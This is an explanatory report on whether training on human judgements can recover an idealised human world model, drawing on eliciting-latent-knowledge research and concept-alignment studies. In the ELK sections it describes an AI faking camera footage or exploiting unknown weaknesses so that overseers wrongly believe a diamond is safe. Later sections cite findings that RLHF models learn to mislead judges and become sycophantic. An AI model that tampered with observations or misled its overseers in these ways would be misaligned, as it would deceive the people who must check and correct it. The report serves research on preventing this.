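# Whether learning from human judgements can recover an idealised human model of the world

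## What it would mean to recover an idealised human model

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots, partly on human judgements, meaning the answers, labels, ratings and choices that people give when asked. A learning algorithm uses these judgements as examples to imitate or scores to maximise, and adjusts the system to fit them. The method is useful when people can produce or recognise a good output but nobody can write down a rule for one.

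Human judges, though, see only part of a situation, have a simplified picture of the world and make mistakes in reasoning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that if people answered every question about their values accurately, only the machine learning could go wrong, but that people have limited knowledge and biases that interact with how a question is asked. For example, people may answer "do you prefer A or B?" less accurately when it is asked on its own than when it is asked in light of an argument.

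So it is natural to hope that a learner could infer, from people's flawed answers, the answers they would give if they reasoned without error. Even if a learner can do this, those answers might not be good enough, since a person can reason perfectly from mistaken beliefs about the world.

### World models

Flawless reasoning needs a world model to work with, meaning an internal representation of what states the world can be in, how likely each one is, and what one would observe in each. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions there first. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found that people in computer vision, robotics and video generation now apply the term to very different systems, with no consensus on what a world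 model fundamentally is. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a modest definition that requires only that a network hold a simplified representation of the current state of the world. In their example, the world is a real living room, and a robot vacuum cleaner's world model is its state on a floor plan.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a fuller definition in 2021, and it makes the idea of an ideal human answer exact. A person's world model is W = (S, P, Ω, O), where:

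- S is the set of possible histories. One history s is a whole sequence of events, for instance which objects exist and how they move about.
- P is a probability distribution over those histories. It covers both how things probably start out (cars on roads, fish in the sea) and how they probably develop (mostly in line with Newton's laws).
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a function that gives, for each history, the observation a person would have in it.

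One more piece connects the model to language. Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over histories, and returns a reply in ordinary words, perhaps that there was a cat in the room until recently but it has probably just left. An ideal reasoner who has observed ω then replies

Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with all the histories, discards every one that would not have produced exactly ω, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one, and computes the answer from the result. This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reasoner makes no mistakes in inference but still uses the person's S, P and O. If S is missing some kind of event, inference cannot add it.

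Christiano uses this simplified formalism because a difficulty that appears even here will probably appear in messier settings too. He does not think that human minds work this way.

### A cat and a camera

Suppose a person thinks there is a cat in a room with probability 0.30, and that the camera in the room is right 95% of the time whether or not a cat is there. Because O allows no randomness of its own, the camera's failures have to go into the histories. That gives four of them:

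| In the room | Camera | Probability | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Right | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | Cat |
| Cat | Wrong | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | No cat |
| No cat | Right | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | No cat |
| No cat | Wrong | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | Cat |

The screen shows a cat. Two histories are consistent with this, with a combined probability of 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.320, and a cat is present in only the first. Correct inference therefore gives a probability of 0.285/0.320 = 0.89 that a cat is present.

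Many people would answer 0.95, but that is the chance of seeing a cat on the screen if there is one in the room, and it ignores the starting probability of 0.30. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. The classic demonstration is the cab problem, which *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* traces to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. The reader has to say how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

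In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) ran an experiment with the same two numbers, for which the correct answer is 41%. More than half of their subjects began with beliefs that fit ignoring the base rate completely, which means answering 80%. The subjects then repeated the task for 200 rounds and learned the true state after each one, but their average answer fell only from 64% to 54%. Another version differed only in that the experimenters told subjects after the first round if their answer was wrong, and the average fell to 43%.

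These subjects had all the information they needed to answer correctly in round one, so the error was in their reasoning, and what they would have said without it is a definite number. That number is easy to compute in the laboratory because subjects are told the base rate and the accuracy. Someone watching a real camera feed has only rough hunches about either, so computing that person's ideal answer requires first working out what those hunches are.

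An AI system watching the same feed also starts with a 0.30 probability that a cat is in the room. But a flicker in the footage, which means nothing to the person, has made the AI 99% sure that the feed is a recording that shows a cat whatever is in the room. It assigns the remaining 1% to the camera being live and working as before. The probability of a cat in the room and a cat on the screen is 0.30 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.29985. For an empty room and a cat on the screen, it is 0.70 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.69335. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.302 that a cat is in the room, given that one is on the screen, so seeing the picture barely changes the AI's estimate.

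Moving the answer from 0.95 to 0.30 takes two different corrections. Correcting the person's reasoning lowers it by 0.06, to 0.89. The other 0.59 comes from correcting their picture of the world, and more careful thought about the same four histories would never supply it. Most of the gap remains even if the person knows that a feed can be a recording. If they also consider a fifth and sixth history in which the feed is a loop, with a total probability of 1%, perfect inference still gives 0.87, because they have no reason to think the feed is a loop now.

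### Four things training might aim at

The example gives four candidates for what a trained system should say when asked how likely it is that a cat is in the room.

| Target | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual answer | What the person really says, errors included | 0.95 |
| Ideal-inference answer | What the person would say after perfect reasoning within their own world model, from the same observations | 0.89 |
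| Translated answer | What the AI believes, converted into the person's concepts | 0.30 |
| Truth | What is in the room | Cat or no cat |

The ideal-inference answer holds the person's world model fixed. Walking into the room to check would give them new evidence, and learning how video loops work would give them new concepts. Either is a larger change than reasoning better. "Perfect reasoning within their own world model" picks out a single answer when there are four histories with exact probabilities, but it may not always do so.

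Conversion is trivial for the translated answer here because the AI and the person both use the concepts of cats and rooms. In general, conversion needs a translation map, written c, from states of the AI's world model to states of the human world model.

The translated answer differs from the truth whenever the AI is ignorant or mistaken. If there is a cat in the room, 0.95 was the closest of the three estimates and 0.30 the furthest off. The reason to prefer 0.30 is its accuracy over many cases, since about three in ten rooms with such a feed will contain a cat if the AI's picture is right.

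No training method can guarantee true answers about matters on which the AI has no information, and the researchers who framed the problem do not require this. In *A problem and three ideas* (2021), Christiano considers a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view, and that would still be missed after a more careful look at the video. On Christiano's account, the wrong label matters only if the AI had some chance of reporting the chair. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets a similar standard, under which a system fails when it gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The paper does not formally define knowing but lists signs of it, including that some feature of the system's computation tracks the fact in question, and that the system does better at its main task because of that feature.

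### Imitation and feedback

In learning by imitation, people write answers and the algorithm adjusts the system to make those answers more probable. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning. After its first round of training, a model only continues text, so it may follow a quiz question with more quiz questions, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses until it answers in the same manner. In the camera example, they would collect clips, ask people how likely it is that a cat is in the room, and train on the written answers. The data would contain the clip and "0.95", but not the starting probability that the person forgot about or the fact that they forgot it.

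In learning by feedback, the system produces answers and people judge them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the usual procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would favour. Finally, they have the first model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the first model to produce answers that score higher. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Feedback requires less of people than imitation does, because someone may recognise a good answer that they could not have written. But their reasoning still affects what the system learns.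 For example, a judge who neglects base rates will reward "0.95" over "0.89".

Feedback of this kind made language models much more useful. Its best-known early result, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts, is that people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT models to those of much larger models without such training. This is good evidence that the method gives people what they prefer, but little evidence about cases where people are wrong, because human preference was also the measure of success. Developers now add a third kind of training in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a piece of software passes its tests, and Lambert describes human feedback as one component among several. The program replaces the human judge only where such a check exists, and nobody has a program that can check whether the camera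 feed shows what is really there.

Of the four targets, the learning algorithm receives only the actual answer directly. Recovering any of the other three depends on the system generalising beyond its data in a particular way.

### Where the question comes from

Christiano described the plainest form of that reliance in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Developers train an AI to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about what is happening in the world. For the question-answering, they train it only on questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI later buys a stock because it expects a merger, they would like it to mention the merger when asked. The hope is that honest reporting is natural for an AI to learn, but predicting what a person would say may be natural too, and it would score just as well on every question people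 can answer.

*A problem and three ideas* offered some remedies, which Christiano called very much work in progress. One was to pair a simple labelling process with a more careful one that catches its errors. Another was to clean the data until no label was wrong in a way the AI could identify. In a follow-up the same year, Christiano considered what would happen if techniques like these worked. Training might then learn the answer ideal inference would give "instead of the human's approximation to it", even though real people make errors and have cognitive limits.

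Christiano then argued that this success would itself be a failure. The ideal reasoner infers the state of the world from observations. If something corrupts those observations, by hacking the camera or building a false village in front of it, the reasoner will rigorously conclude that all is well. The consequences get worse if another system chooses its actions by how good these answers sound. A doctored feed can show more safety than anything in the real world could achieve, so a search for the best-sounding future would tend to find doctored feeds. Christiano wanted the translated answer, and now aimed to avoid the ideal-inference answer.

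*Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, superseded that follow-up in December 2021 and has supplied the vocabulary since. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by the camera footage predicted for each plan. A trained answerer is called a direct translator if it gives the translated answer, and a human simulator if it predicts what a person would say on seeing the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows the difference with two predicted futures that have identical footage, though the diamond is on its pedestal in the first and gone in the second. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes for both futures, while the direct translator answers yes for the first and no for the second.

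A human simulator could reason perfectly within the human world model, without copying human mistakes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond and is watched by a camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. To produce training examples that would fool an onlooker but still have correct labels, a trusted person operates the vault, tampers with the camera through one of these weaknesses and records what really happened. A human who checks only a few of the other weaknesses sees nothing wrong, but the perfect simulator checks all hundred and catches the tampering. If the AI then finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulator finds all hundred weaknesses untouched and reports that the diamond is safe.

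## How human and machine world models differ

The transistor attack succeeds because the AI's world model includes a kind of event that the person's leaves out. Christiano's formalism allows for this by giving the AI its own world model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), with the same four parts as the human W. The two models share the observations Ω, since a person and an AI can watch the same video. They may differ on which histories are possible, how likely each one is, and what footage each would produce.

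In the cat example, the AI and the person shared the same concepts, but in other cases the concepts themselves differ. Where a person sees three objects in a bag, an AI may track thousands of small parts that join and separate, so "how many things are in the bag?" has no ready answer. A person may treat "tree" as a basic category, while an AI sorts plants by a scheme in which no group corresponds to trees. An AI may track a diamond's position to the millimetre when the diamond's owner only wants to know whether it is still in the vault. An AI may also represent causes, such as individual bacteria, that are absent from the person's model. When two world models divide the world into different kinds of things, researchers call this an ontology mismatch.

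### Translating directly

The translation map c, a function from S′ to S, takes a history in the AI's model and returns the history in the person's model that describes the same events. For the diamond, c turns any coordinates inside the vault's walls into "in the vault" and any coordinates beyond the border into "out of the country". It maps a huge number of AI states to each human state.

The AI is rarely certain, so in practice c acts on probabilities. Suppose that after watching the footage the AI gives a probability of 0.55 to positions on the pedestal, 0.15 to positions on the vault floor, and 0.30 to positions abroad. The person's model has one state for the first two, so c adds them, and the result is 0.70 for "in the vault" and 0.30 for "out of the country". The translated answer is then

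Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

All the inference here uses the AI's P′ and O′. The person contributes only the set of states S and the meanings of the words.

Christiano assumed that the human world model is rich enough for such a map to make sense, but some cases are still awkward. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, it isn't clear whether c should round this to "sick" or "not sick". Christiano thought it would be better for the AI to explain the nuance than to round, though he did not think safety depended on it.

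### Translating by way of the footage

There is a second route from S′ to S, and it needs no correspondence between the two sets of concepts. Start with a state of the AI's model, work out what the camera would show, and ask what a person would infer from that picture. Christiano writes this indirect map as c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

It returns a probability distribution, because several human histories usually fit the same footage. A human simulator that reasons without error in effect uses c*.

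The room with the camera shows where the two maps differ. The person still has the four histories, with a 0.30 chance of a cat and a camera that is right 95% of the time.

| AI's state | On the screen | c gives | c* gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the room, live feed | Cat | Cat, camera right | 0.89 cat, 0.11 no cat |
| Empty room, live feed | No cat | No cat, camera right | 0.98 no cat, 0.02 cat |
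| Empty room, looped recording of a cat | Cat | No cat, camera wrong | 0.89 cat, 0.11 no cat |

The maps c and c* nearly agree when the feed is live, but when it is a recording they disagree about whether there is a cat. The map c* has to give the same result for the recording as for a real cat, because the two situations differ only in ways that don't show on the screen. The person's model does include a history that fits the faked feed, in which there is no cat and the camera is wrong, but only c maps the faked state to it. To the person, the fault looks like random malfunction, while the AI's model contains the mechanism behind it.

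If people mostly label live feeds, both maps fit their labels well. Which map a learner ends up with depends partly on how long a description of c must be, which a later section discusses.

### What gets lost

The two maps lose different information. The direct map c drops whatever the person has no concept for. If the AI models bacteria and the person doesn't, the translated history includes the fact that Alice is sick but not which bacteria live where. Her recovery or decline then looks like chance, because the translation omits the facts that would explain it.

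The loss would be worse for someone with no concept of sickness, for instance if novel microscopic machines were affecting Alice in unfamiliar ways. In that person's model, her coughing would be pure noise, and its consequences would be predicted badly. Christiano adds that real people are more flexible than this, and can think "something is wrong with Alice and it is making her cough" without knowing what is wrong.

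The indirect map c* drops whatever leaves no trace in the observations, including facts the person has words for, such as that the room is empty. Near its end, this report discusses whether people can do without what c drops.

### Recognising the right map by making changes

If nobody can write c down, there may still be a test that c passes and c* fails. Christiano started from the idea that c* behaves erratically around faked footage. For example, a looped recording with no visible seam and a version in which the picture jumps once a minute are close together in the AI's model. But a person who sees the jump will suspect a fake, and one who doesn't will believe the cat is there, so c* maps the two states to very different places. The direct map, c, sends both to "fake".

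Christiano was not sure that closeness between states is a natural notion, so he proposed a more general version based on changes described in words. Let t be such a change, for example "suppose the camera rotated a little to the left". Let f′(t, s′) be the AI's state after the change and f(t, s) the person's state after the same change. A correct map should then satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

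Changing the world and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the change. Mathematicians say that the map commutes with the change.

In the looped-recording example, turning the camera in the AI's model leaves the picture unchanged because the recording keeps playing. Under c, both sides of the condition come out as "fake feed, camera turned". Under c*, the person on the left side sees an unchanged picture of a cat and infers an ordinary live feed from a camera that nobody has touched. On the right side, c* first translates the faked state as most likely a live feed of a cat, and turning the camera then produces a live feed from a new angle. The two sides disagree, so the condition rules out c*.

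The problem with this test is that a learner would have to work out f′ along with the map, because people know roughly what a rotated camera does in their own model but can't read the AI's internal states. Christiano thought it very hard to learn any such relationship in the AI's model without using c* to carry it over from the human one. In the example, a learner could define "rotating the camera" as moving to whatever AI state produces the footage a person would expect after a rotation. The faked state would then go to one in which the recording itself shows the cat from a new angle, and c* would pass the test. Christiano found the approach appealing but could not see how to make anything like it work.

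Engineers can check a condition of the same form when they control one side of it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied AI agents that learn to predict how their own internal states will change after each action. They call such a model faithful if it meets two requirements. First, encoding the environment's state and then predicting the next step internally must give the same result as letting the real environment take that step and then encoding it. Second, the internal state must preserve the full state of the environment, which is a stricter requirement than anyone places on c. To measure the first requirement, they compared the internal state a model predicted many steps ahead with the state it reached after seeing what really happened. A score of 100% means that the two always match.

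The environments were simple simulations, including one in which the agent must swing a pole upright on a moving cart. The agent TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 878 on this task when given the exact physical state, and its internal predictions scored 83% after 30 steps. A version given one image at a time, plus the true velocities, earned nearly the same reward, 865, but its predictions scored 5%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that rate actions and outcomes directly, and planned with its internal predictions alone. Image-based agents did much worse on the pole and on a pendulum, which suggests that the removed parts had been making up for poor predictions.

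Here the researchers knew the environment's true rules, so they already had half of what the condition requires. A learner looking for c would not have this advantage, and if the AI's internal dynamics are this unreliable, there may be no good f′ to find in them. The systems were small, and the researchers present them as counterexamples without claiming that all such models fail.

### Do people and machines group things alike?

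The search for c would be much easier if machines already used human concepts. Psychologists can study how people organise concepts by showing them three items and asking which is the odd one out. With enough answers, a program can place every item in a space where similar items lie close together. Researchers can do the same for a machine.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises one such comparison, in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on 1,854 objects. The judgements came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that also takes images. Each group's judgements gave a space of 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories.

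A larger survey found that models vary a good deal in how closely they agree with people, and that more able models do not always agree more. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 similarity judgements from each of 77 open models on 128 everyday concepts, such as "lion" and "banjo". They rotated and scaled each model's space to fit one built from the answers of 12,340 people, and measured how much of the human arrangement it explained. The best predictor of agreement was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Larger models agreed more with people, but size explained nothing further once the analysis included instruction training and details of the architecture. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than open models that score much lower on standard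 tests, while FastText, a far simpler program that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, agreed notably well.

The result for instruction training is relevant because that training uses human judgements. In the few model families with public snapshots from different training stages, agreement rose after the model learned to imitate human-approved responses, and rose again after training on preferences. It changed less after training on automatically checked answers. This is consistent with the idea that human judgements make a model's concepts more like people's, although Studdiford and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational.

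The match is also uneven. In the same survey, it was better for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and worse for words with several meanings. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggests that some of the disagreements may arise because people sometimes pair things by association, such as "cat" with "meow", while language models more often pair things of the same type, such as "cat" with "rat". The paper bases this on a small set of examples and draws no strong conclusion.

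People do not fully agree with one another either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of the model LLaMA3-70B to predict which of three items people would choose as the odd one out. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model's accuracy stayed below a ceiling of about 68%, estimated from how far people agree among themselves. Because people disagree this much, even a perfect account of the average person would often mispredict an individual.

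These studies are weaker evidence about c than they appear. Du and Studdiford both questioned the models and analysed their replies. A human simulator, which has its own alien concepts but is good at predicting what people say, would do well on such a test. Reading internal representations directly, as the LLaMA3-70B study did, avoids this problem. But all of this work concerns familiar objects that people can recognise, and c* goes wrong only when something has happened that people cannot see.

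### Do capable models converge?

Another reason for optimism is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images. If this is right, there may be one natural way to represent the world, and people may be close to it too.

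The evidence has since become harder to interpret. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size alone can raise its similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the data many times to see what score two models would get by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are near neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

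You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that that comparison mixed up the question of whether to look at local or overall structure with the question of whether to compare links between items or exact distances. They separated the two questions using 1,024 pictures with matching texts and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. For local structure, they counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. For overall structure, they built the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model and counted the links the two networks shared. On both measures, every pairing agreed more than chance would predict, and larger models generally agreed more.

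You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. They set the strictness with τ, where smaller values are stricter. At τ = 0.1, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the overall agreement remained, and at τ = 0.01, less than 6% of either did. Part of this drop is automatic, since at τ = 0.01 a 1% disagreement in length already cuts the credit for a link to 37%. The advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter. This is more informative than the drop itself, because the advantage should have persisted if models were converging on the same exact geometry.

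Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that applying the correction to this maximum can erase a real trend towards overall convergence. If so, whether models converge in overall structure remains open.

Agreement about which concepts are neighbours would help translation by making it easier to locate a familiar concept inside an unfamiliar model. But these experiments compare machines with other machines, which learned from text and pictures that people made. Some of the agreement may come from that shared source, in which case it would be weak evidence about concepts that an AI develops for things people have never described.

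### Good predictions from a patchwork of rules

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's world model is at least as good as the person's, but an AI can predict very well without such a model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. Its predictions of the planets' positions in new sequences explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

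The simulation uses Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force on a planet is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

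They found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a transformer trained on records of games and trained it further on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the current board. A network that represents the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually give different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while a network with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers had a model reconstruct the board directly, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the model had recovered enough of the board to predict which moves could come next.

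The function c, which maps AI states to human states, can fail even without exotic causes. It can map many AI states to one human state, but not one AI state to two human states. If an AI's model represents two boards as the same state and a person tells them apart, no choice of c can recover the difference.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to design choices. The original network received positions as labels for 7,000 separate bins along each axis, and it started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from its internal codes explained only 86% of the variation, and a network needs a good map of space to compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from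 building up.

The network learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With the last two, its internal states encoded the gravitational forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. With the last 100, they encoded the forces less exactly, at about 0.9, but encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit at about 0.998. So the first network had something like Newton's account of planetary motion, and the second had something like Kepler's earlier one, which describes the shape of the orbit without explaining it.

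The result counts against the strongest reading of Vafa's experiment, that transformers of this kind cannot learn the true law. It gives less reason to expect that networks and people will share concepts. The two networks learned from the same kind of data but came to represent different things, and the Keplerian one made better predictions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the Keplerian network, even if the people asking it questions wanted to talk about forces. Liu and colleagues also point out that they found forces and ellipses only because they knew to look for them.

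### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that limits what an agent with a patchwork model can do. It concerns agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and the agent tries to maximise a utility that depends on some of them. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value. Suppose the agent knows which intervention has taken place, and would choose optimally after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. Then, for almost all such environments, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility.

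The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified example, suppose a doctor with no other information should treat a patient exactly when the chance of disease is above 50%, and we want to know the disease rate r on a ward. We ask what the doctor would do if a random fraction p of the patients had been infected and the rest were as before. The disease rate would then be p + (1 − p)r. If the doctor switches to treating at p = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so r must be 0.2. With enough such questions, we can recover the whole network of causes, including variables the doctor never observes.

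If the agent's choices fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is still approximately right, though it may miss some weak causal links. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proofs assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the relevant environment variables, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over time, and shows that an agent optimising only for the immediate result need not learn how its actions change the world.

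All of this is consistent with the orbit experiment. Vafa's network predicted well on more orbits of the kind it had trained on, while the theorem requires good decisions after every local change to the environment. Few if any real systems meet that standard, so the theorem is best read as describing what systems tend towards as they become more robust.

The theorem partly helps with translation. If an agent's success depends on what the camera shows, and the agent copes with every change to the room and the camera, then its behaviour must carry information about how the cat, the camera and any tampering produce the picture. This is the information that c* discards. But the theorem assumes a list of variables that the theorist has chosen, and it describes the interventions in the same terms. It shows that the agent's choices are enough to recover the causal relations among those variables.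 It does not show that the agent stores them in any form resembling human concepts, or how to find the part of its internal state that corresponds to "there is a cat in the room". It also does not cover variables that have no influence on the agent's utility, which may include things that people care about.

### People simplify on purpose

The human side of the map is less fixed than the symbol S suggests. People often plan with a picture that leaves out things they know or could easily notice, because a simpler picture takes less effort. Mark Ho and colleagues, who call this simplified picture a construal, proposed in 2022 that people choose which details to include according to how much each helps with the task. Someone finding a way through a maze may ignore the exact shape of an obstacle and just walk around it.

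An observer who overlooks how someone's concepts differ from their own can badly misjudge what that person wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that the person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

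The standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, makes this assumption. It looks for the rewards R that best explain a person's actions ζ, given the true rules T for what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards together with the simplified rules T̃ that the person may be using:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They also give a bound on how much the choice can matter. If one learner allows for construals and another doesn't, the difference between the total rewards they earn on the real task is at most

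γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖.

R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward's weight shrinks with each further step into the future. The last term is the largest gap between the true and simplified rules for any single action. Suppose R_max is 1, γ is 0.9, and the person assigns at most 5% of the probability to the wrong outcomes for any action, which makes the last term 0.1. The bound is then 9, while the best and worst possible total rewards are only 20 apart. Because this is an upper limit, it shows that a small conceptual error could do a lot of damage, but not that it usually does.

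To see whether the damage occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues built mazes with two goals, pink and yellow. Some obstacles had notches that a traveller could walk through, but not every traveller knew this. In the hardest case, a simulated traveller preferred the pink goal but did not know about the notches, so it could reach pink in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with confidence that the traveller preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

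The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preference correctly, and in the other three, at least 98% did. Their inferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's. Each correlation is based on only four cases, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that people take each other's construals into account.

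The same ambiguity arises when people judge an AI's work. Someone who approves a plan because its predicted footage looks fine may want good footage, or may want the diamond and not know that footage can be faked. Such ambiguity was easy to resolve in the maze experiment because the researchers told participants that travellers might overlook the notches and gave the joint method only two construals to choose between. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough.

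## How errors in human judgement enter the training signal

A training set records what a person chose but not why. If someone approves the wrong plan, the learner gets the same data whether the person was tired, reasoned badly or had been looking at a faked picture. At least five kinds of error can be responsible:

- Inattention and noise: the person skims, clicks the wrong button, or would answer differently tomorrow.
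- Faulty reasoning: the person has the information they need but draws the wrong conclusion from it, as in base-rate neglect.
- Missing information: the person can't see the part of the situation that matters.
- False beliefs about how the world works: the person thinks, for example, that a safe path is slippery.
- False beliefs about the AI: the person is wrong about what it did, or about what it is able to do.

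Perfect attention and reasoning would remove the first two kinds of error. The other three come from the person's observations and world model, so they would largely remain in the ideal-inference answer.

When a system learns by imitating people, their wrong answers become training examples. A system that learns from feedback instead interprets it using a mathematical model of how people choose, and that model determines how an error affects what the system learns.

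### The standard preference model

Suppose a person compares two courses of events, x and y. Let G(x) be the return of x, meaning the total reward it contains by the person's own standards. The standard model gives the probability that the person prefers x as

P(x ≻ y) = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The number β sets how reliable the person is. If β is 1, the person picks each option 50% of the time when the two are equally good, and picks the better one 88% of the time when the gap in value is 2 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but mostly when the options are close in value.

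A learner uses the formula in reverse, so if people choose x 88% of the time, it infers a gap of 2. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) recounts an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return of every course of events, up to a constant that has no effect on which behaviour is best. If people chose this way, a learner with enough comparisons could therefore identify the best behaviour despite their mistakes.

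Real noise only partly fits the model. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues collected preferences between driving videos from 259 people, but kept the data of only 146 after quality checks. One check asked whether a normal drive was better than a crash into a guardrail. Someone who isn't watching will get an easy comparison wrong as often as a hard one. Suppose a tenth of all answers are random. A gap of 6.9 then produces 95% agreement instead of 99.9%, and the learner infers a gap of 2.9. The ranking stays the same, and averaging over many judges helps to reveal it, but the learner underestimates how much people care about large differences.

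Faulty reasoning does more damage, because it violates the assumption that only G affects the choice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Suppose a judge cares only about accuracy but mistakenly rates confident answers 2 points higher. The learner will infer a reward of accuracy plus 2 points for confidence, because nothing in the comparisons marks those points as a mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process, in which preference data skew the reward and the trained model becomes more likely to agree uncritically.

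### The bridge that was open all along

A false belief about the world can pass for a preference even when the person reasons perfectly. Suppose someone walks to work by a route of 10 steps. A route over a bridge takes only 4, but the person wrongly believes that the bridge is closed. A learner watches these walks to find out what the person wants. It assumes that the person knows the map, that each step costs 1, and that crossing the bridge may have some extra cost c. The bridge route then costs 4 + c and the other route costs 10. Since the person keeps choosing the longer one, the learner concludes that

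4 + c > 10, so c > 6.

The true value of c is 0. The false belief distorted the learned reward because the reward was the only thing the learner could adjust.

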